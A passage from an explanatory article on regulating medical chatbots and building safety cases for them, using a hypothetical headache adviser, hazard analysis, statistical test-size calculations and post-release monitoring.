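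### Tighter rules or wider access?

Supporters of tighter rules argue that regulators should not let a product's label outweigh what it plainly does. Martin, in *AI in Medicine*, contends that ChatGPT Health's intended use includes referral and diagnosis from symptoms, and that the FDA should therefore act against it as an unregulated device. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants greater oversight of chatbots however companies market them. ChatGPT Health became available to the public before independent researchers had tested it, and it missed some emergencies in the first independent test.

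Provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). These groups have an interest in avoiding liability, but the trials of clinicians support their point. A doctor who reads one reply can easily overlook a missing fact, while a developer can test a model on thousands of incomplete cases before releasing it.

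The argument against strict rules is that they could take useful advice away from people who have no doctor to ask. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a poorly calibrated regulatory system could delay patients' access to helpful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents businesses, including model developers, but it supports the FDA's idea of matching the rules to the risk.

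Free the People's *Health AI Exposes Regulatory Rot at the FDA* objects more specifically that a company takes a legal risk when it improves a chatbot's medical advice, because the FDA regulates by intent. A chatbot that asks about sudden onset and then recommends an ambulance looks more like a medical device than one that gives general information about headaches. The rules could therefore discourage the questions that would protect the student. So far, this risk has not stopped OpenAI from building health tests and a health product, though it may have deterred smaller companies.

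Regulating software by what it does would reduce that problem, because giving vague answers would no longer exempt a chatbot from the rules. But if every general chatbot needed approval before it could discuss symptoms, many developers might make theirs refuse, and the student would have to decide by herself whether to go to hospital.

The FDA is considering accepting more uncertainty about medical devices before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists repeated testing and clinicians' review of sample outputs among the options. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) notes that the agency may need new legal powers for this and has been reluctant to make such trades in the past.

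Monitoring incomplete cases would require reviewing conversations and also contacting some users afterwards or, with their permission, checking their medical records. A clinician who read the student's chat could see that the chatbot never asked how the headache began, but would not learn that it had come on suddenly or what happened to her after the chat.

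## What would have to be shown before relying on such a system?

A developer or health service would have to show that the system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence from people like its intended users. A high score on a medical test can't show this. In the headache example, telling everyone to rest was right for 98% of people but did the most harm. Engineers who build safety-critical systems set out the full argument in an *assurance case*, which many call a safety case.

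An assurance case begins with a claim about a particular use, such as "this adviser is acceptably safe for adults with a new headache". The developer divides the claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each and records the remaining doubts. A critic can then dispute a specific claim instead of the product as a whole. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, the Health Foundation has argued that writing one helps expose hidden assumptions about what risk is acceptable.

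### Methods for devices and machine learning

ISO 14971 (ISO, 2019), an international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm and a *hazardous situation* as one that exposes people to a hazard. For the headache adviser in the last section, the hazard is definite advice given when a missing fact could make it unsafe. The hazardous situation arises when a student with a brain bleed reads "wait two days". The harm is any damage the bleed does while she waits.

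Manufacturers must estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, reduce the risk, and decide whether they can accept the remaining risk. The ISO standard requires them to set objective criteria for that decision but doesn't specify an acceptable level. In principle, a company could follow the standard and still accept a rate of missed emergencies that most doctors would reject.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adds a method for software that learns from data. Its six stages are defining the software's role, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces part of the written argument.

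Much of the work is turning a general aim into something testers can measure. In a driving example, "identify pedestrians near the crossing" becomes a limit on how much larger the detected outline may be than the pedestrian. For the headache adviser, "don't reassure someone who has a brain bleed" could become "don't recommend rest until the user has said how quickly the pain reached its worst".

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* applies AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a system for sepsis treatment. The method fits a general language model less well because Hawkins and colleagues concentrate on models that learn from labelled examples before release, usually to sort things into categories. Two of the six stages also require evidence about the training data and the training itself, which a company that licenses GPT or Claude can't inspect. The company would have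 to rely on tests of the model's behaviour and on controls outside the model.

Newer guidance doesn't fill this gap. In June, ISO (2026) published advice on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, but it excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. The certification organisation NSF calls this exclusion "conceptually leaky" because language models are machine-learning models too (*Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion*, 2026). *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) does extend safety cases to general-purpose models and covers privacy and fairness as well as safety.

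### A safety case from NHS hospitals

The nearest published example is the safety case in Aftab's thesis, *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)* (2025), for a program that phones NHS patients after cataract surgery. The program, called Hinata in the thesis, asks about five symptoms, including severe pain and flashing lights, and decides whether the patient should return to hospital.

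Aftab examined each flow of information in the system and asked what would happen if it were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong. Aftab identified four hazards this way, including under-referral and over-referral. In workshops, developers and clinicians gave under-referral a severity of 4 out of 5, because a missed retinal detachment can permanently damage a patient's sight, and a likelihood of 2. Multiplying these gave 8, a score that required strong controls. Over-referral scored 4 (2 × 2), which counted as acceptable.

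The participants based the likelihood scores on their judgment of the design, not on a count of missed patients. The component that interprets replies has to recognise only 90% of statements about critical symptoms, so the argument depends on later checks to catch the rest. Hinata repeats key symptoms back to the patient, and human reviewers check a routine sample of calls and those where the program is uncertain. A call that the program misinterprets with high confidence may therefore never reach a reviewer.

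Hinata also has an easier task than a chatbot, because its five symptoms are fixed in advance. In *MATRIX*, Lim, He and colleagues (2025) applied a similar hazard analysis to language models that take a patient's history. They listed 17 kinds of patient input, 28 behaviours expected of a safe system and 40 ways those behaviours could fail. They then tested five models in 2,100 simulated conversations covering 14 of the hazards.

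A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether each conversation was hazardous. In a separate check on 240 conversations, it caught 99.9% of the hazardous ones, compared with 95% for clinicians, and both wrongly flagged 16% of the safe ones. However, another language model had planted the hazards, which may have made them easier to spot than natural ones. The tests are useful, but they don't fully establish that any particular product is safe.

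### A safety argument for the headache adviser

The adviser's top claim might read: "For adults in Britain who describe their own new headache in English, version 1.0 is acceptably safe for deciding how urgently to seek care." This wording excludes children, and it excludes the son who asks about his mother. The claim also needs a definition of "acceptably safe". The two limits used here are invented:

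- The adviser gives insufficiently urgent advice to fewer than 1 in 1,000 people who have an emergency.
- It sends no more than 15% of people without an emergency to hospital.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest taking such limits from an existing system, from standards, or from the views of experts and users. A health service could, for example, measure how often its nurse telephone line misses emergencies and require the language model to do at least as well.

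Meeting one limit makes the other harder to meet. In the headache example, asking about sudden onset sent 10% of people without a bleed to hospital, which is within the limit, but missed 10% of the bleeds, which is 100 times the permitted rate. The adviser would also have to ask about other red flags, such as fever, a stiff neck or weakness on one side, and each extra question would send more people to hospital unnecessarily. If the adviser can't meet both limits, the health service must either openly relax one of them or not use the adviser.

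The table traces the hazard to its causes. Each control needs its own evidence.

| Cause | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The user leaves out a fact | Ask about every red flag, whatever the first message contains | Paired cases that differ in one withheld fact |
| The model doesn't ask | Ordinary software keeps the list of questions | Software tests, and logs showing that each question appeared |
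| The model stops early | No advice to stay at home until each red flag has an answer | Share of conversations that obtained enough facts |
| The model silently assumes a value | State the facts behind the advice, and ask again when confidence is low | Comparison with the transcript, and confidence tests |
| The user misreads a question or reply | Plain wording, a summary to confirm, and one clear action | Trials with real users |
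| The user stops answering | Give the urgent advice before the questions | Clinicians' ratings of conversations cut off after each message |
| The answers don't settle the case | Transfer the user to a nurse | Waiting times, and follow-up of transferred patients |

In a paired case, testers script two patients with the same brain bleed. One writes that the headache came on suddenly, while the other mentions this only when asked. Both should get the same advice. A system that sent everyone to hospital would pass this test, so testers add a third patient, who says when asked that the pain built up slowly and who has no red flags. A fourth case withholds a fact that can't affect the advice, to check that the system doesn't delay urgent help by asking about that fact.

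The user may have supplied the decisive fact weeks earlier. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, a language model rated real conversations twice, once in isolation and once with a summary of what the user had previously told ChatGPT. About one in four conversations rated safe in isolation were rated unsafe for that user when the summary was included. Some paired cases should therefore put the fact in an earlier conversation and check whether the adviser uses it.

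Testers need to measure early stopping separately because a model can stop asking questions too soon and still guess the right advice, as in the logic puzzles. They would count the conversations that ended with enough information to determine the advice. When the list of red flags is fixed, they can check this by trying every combination of missing answers and seeing whether the advice changes.

A model's stated confidence offers little protection against its unstated assumptions. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), average confidence without reference material was 94.9% for right answers and 86.8% for wrong ones. A confidence threshold that accepted most right answers would probably accept many wrong ones too. Stating the assumption is more useful because the user can correct it: "I'm assuming the pain built up over hours.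 If it reached its worst within a minute, go to hospital now." Testers can then change the assumed fact and check that the advice changes.

A model can ask the right questions and still miss important information if people misunderstand the questions. Suppose, using invented percentages, that some people with a bleed don't mention its sudden onset, the model asks 98% of them about it, and 90% of those asked answer correctly. The model still misses the sudden onset in 11.8% of these people. Asking all of them would lower that figure only to 10%. Rewording the question so that 98% answer correctly would lower it to about 4%, even if the model still didn't ask 2% of them. Only a trial with real users can measure the actual percentages, because simulated patients predicted people's difficulties poorly in the Oxford experiment.

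Testers can check whether a system is safe for users who leave early by stopping test conversations after each message and having clinicians judge whether the latest message would be safe to act on by itself. A system that asks ten sensible questions and mentions hospital only in its eleventh message would fail this test.

A transfer to a nurse helps only if the nurse can question the user directly. The service also needs enough nurses. If the adviser handles 10,000 conversations a day and transfers 5% of them, and each transfer takes a nurse ten minutes, the service needs about 83 hours of nursing time a day.

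### How many emergencies must the test include?

Suppose the adviser handles *n* emergencies and misses none. If its true miss rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, an adviser that misses none of 30 emergencies could still have a true miss rate of about 10%. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a test needs about 3,000 emergencies, and more if the adviser misses any.

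| Missed emergencies in the test | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Emergencies needed to support 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | about 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | about 10,500 |

The developer has to choose the number of test cases in advance. Adding cases after each miss until the result looks good enough would give a weak system too many chances to pass. In the final draft of its machine-learning guidance, ISO (2026) similarly recommends setting acceptance criteria at the start, so that test results can't influence them. The guidance excludes language models, but this advice is just as sensible for them.

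Even a good system can fail this test. One with a true miss rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of the limit, has about a 63% chance of missing at least one of 3,000 emergencies. A developer who expects a few misses should plan a larger test.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, which they rarely are. ChatGPT Health gave the right answer in all 128 responses to four textbook emergencies. If those responses were independent, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 2.3%. But if each emergency counts as a single case, there are only four, and the exact formula gives 53%. The responses amount to somewhere between four and 128 independent cases, probably nearer to four, because changing a patient's race or sex barely changed the answers.

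In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, the chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. If all 415 had been independent, the 95% interval would run from about 3.7% to 8.2%. But the researchers gave the same 28 emergency vignettes to all 15 chatbots, so they had to adjust for the repetition. The adjusted interval ran from 1.8% to 15.9%, about three times as wide.

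It is still useful to run the same case more than once because, as *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) points out, AI systems can give different outputs for identical inputs. Ten runs can show that a system recommends hospital nine times and rest once for the same patient. A test therefore needs many different patients and several runs for each, but only the different patients should count toward the 3,000.

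Those patients also have to resemble the people who will use the adviser. Clinicians who write test cases tend to include the facts that make a condition recognisable, whereas a frightened person may write only "my head is killing me". Rare conditions are also harder to test. If only 30 of the 3,000 emergencies are brain bleeds, the true miss rate for bleeds could still be about 10% even if the system catches all 30. The NHS's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* warns that high performance isn't the same as safe performance, partly because a good overall score can hide failures on conditions that are rare in the data.

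Real emergencies would be better evidence, but collecting enough of them takes a long time. If 2% of users have an emergency, as in the headache example, finding 3,000 requires following up 150,000 people. Testers could instead use real first messages from a nurse telephone line and script the patient's later answers from the medical record, although the record might not contain what the adviser asks about.

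An adviser that sends everybody to hospital would pass all of these tests, because it would never miss an emergency. This risk is realistic, since about 97% of the errors in the psychiatric study were advice that was too urgent. The limit on over-triage therefore needs its own test, with people who don't have an emergency. If the adviser sends 130 of 1,000 such people to hospital, the upper bound on its over-triage rate is just under 15%, and it passes. This test needs fewer cases because the limit is much less strict.

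### After release

A safety case applies only to the version that the developer tested. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, the share of high-risk conversations rose with successive models from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. This result gives a health service no reason to assume that an upgrade is safe, although the newer models may not have been worse. People may have trusted them with harder questions, and the study scored each conversation by its worst message, which makes long conversations look riskier.

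Small tests can't settle the matter either. The psychiatric study compared older and newer chatbots within each of four families. The newer chatbots recognised a larger share of emergencies in two families, a smaller share in one and the same share in the other. The largest change, 7.1 percentage points, amounts to only two of the 28 vignettes.

The adviser's developer would need a contract that keeps the underlying model fixed until any new version has passed the tests. Some of the test cases should be new and secret each time, because a developer can tune a model to pass familiar ones. According to NSF, manufacturers are expected under the new ISO guidance to plan what will trigger retraining and when to return to an earlier version. Hinata's developers, for example, must retrain its language component at least every quarter, or when accuracy in use drops by more than 3%.

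Reports of harm can reveal new kinds of failure. Reiter (2026) notes in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that the UK and many other countries require reports of harmful incidents with medicines and medical devices, but as of April had no comparable requirement for chatbots. Voluntary collections such as the AI Incident Database exist, but few people know about them. The existing reporting rules would cover the headache adviser because it is a medical device.

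Even compulsory reporting would miss harm that nobody connects with the chatbot, so an absence of reports is little evidence of safety unless someone has looked for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harmful events whenever it reports none. Regulators advise against using voluntary reports to calculate how common a drug's side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

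Even without knowing users' outcomes, the developer can at least use conversation logs to check whether the controls worked. It can count how often a red-flag question went unanswered, how often users left before the advice appeared, and what share of users the adviser sent to hospital. A sudden change in any of these would be a reason to investigate.

Automated judges can screen far more conversations than clinicians can, but false alarms soon become a burden. Suppose the adviser has 100,000 conversations a month and 0.5% of them are hazardous. A judge as accurate as the one Lim and colleagues tested would catch nearly all 500, but it would also flag about 15,900 safe ones, so only about 3% of its alerts would be correct. Checking every alert, at five minutes each, would take clinicians nearly 1,400 hours a month. The developer could instead have clinicians check a random sample of the alerts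 and a smaller sample of the conversations that raised none.

Estimating the miss rate requires finding out what happened to patients, including those the system told to stay at home. A study of hospital patients alone would leave out anyone who followed bad advice and never went to hospital. A health service could ask a random sample of users for permission to check their records 30 days later, and emergency departments could ask patients whether they had consulted a chatbot first.

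Searching existing records is cheaper but less complete, because it finds only the cases in which a patient mentioned the chatbot and a clinician wrote it down. Reiter describes a Danish study by Olsen and colleagues that searched psychiatric notes from 1.5 million people and found 38 cases in which chatbot use had caused harm, for instance by reinforcing delusions.

### Which claims could a developer support today?

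| Claim | Could present evidence or methods support it? |
|---|---|
| The adviser asks about every listed red flag before it recommends staying at home | Yes, if ordinary software controls the questions |
| It gives the same advice when a scripted patient reveals a fact only on request | Yes, for one version and similar cases |
| Users understand its questions and act on its advice | Not without a trial of this adviser |
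| It misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies | No |
| A clinician will catch what it misses | No, unless that clinician can question the patient and the service has tested the arrangement |
| A general chatbot is acceptably safe for any symptom | No |

Current evidence does not come close to supporting the claim about missed emergencies. The psychiatric study's best estimate was 55 times the limit of 1 in 1,000, and the lower end of its interval was still 18 times the limit. That study covered different conditions and gave the chatbots all the facts, so a headache adviser might do better or worse. But no test described so far has included close to 3,000 independent emergencies.

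A developer could gather evidence by first using the adviser under supervision. Nurses would read each conversation as it happened, ask anything the adviser had left out, and give the final advice themselves. This would produce real messages and a record of every correction without leaving patients to rely on the adviser. Google's trial with about 100 patients worked in a similar way, but a trial of that size can't detect rare failures. Nurses should also record their own judgment on some cases before they see the adviser's, because its mistakes could otherwise influence the judgments used to evaluate it.

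The claim for a general chatbot fails for a different reason, which is the number of situations it would have to cover. Lim and colleagues needed 40 hazardous scenarios for history-taking alone, and a chatbot also answers questions about medicines, test results, diets and other people's children. A developer could write separate safety cases for the most common dangerous complaints, such as headache, chest pain and breathlessness. For other complaints, the chatbot could check for general signs of an emergency, give general information, and tell the user where to get individual advice. This default would need testing too, because the chatbot has to classify "my head is killing me" as a headache instead of applying the default.
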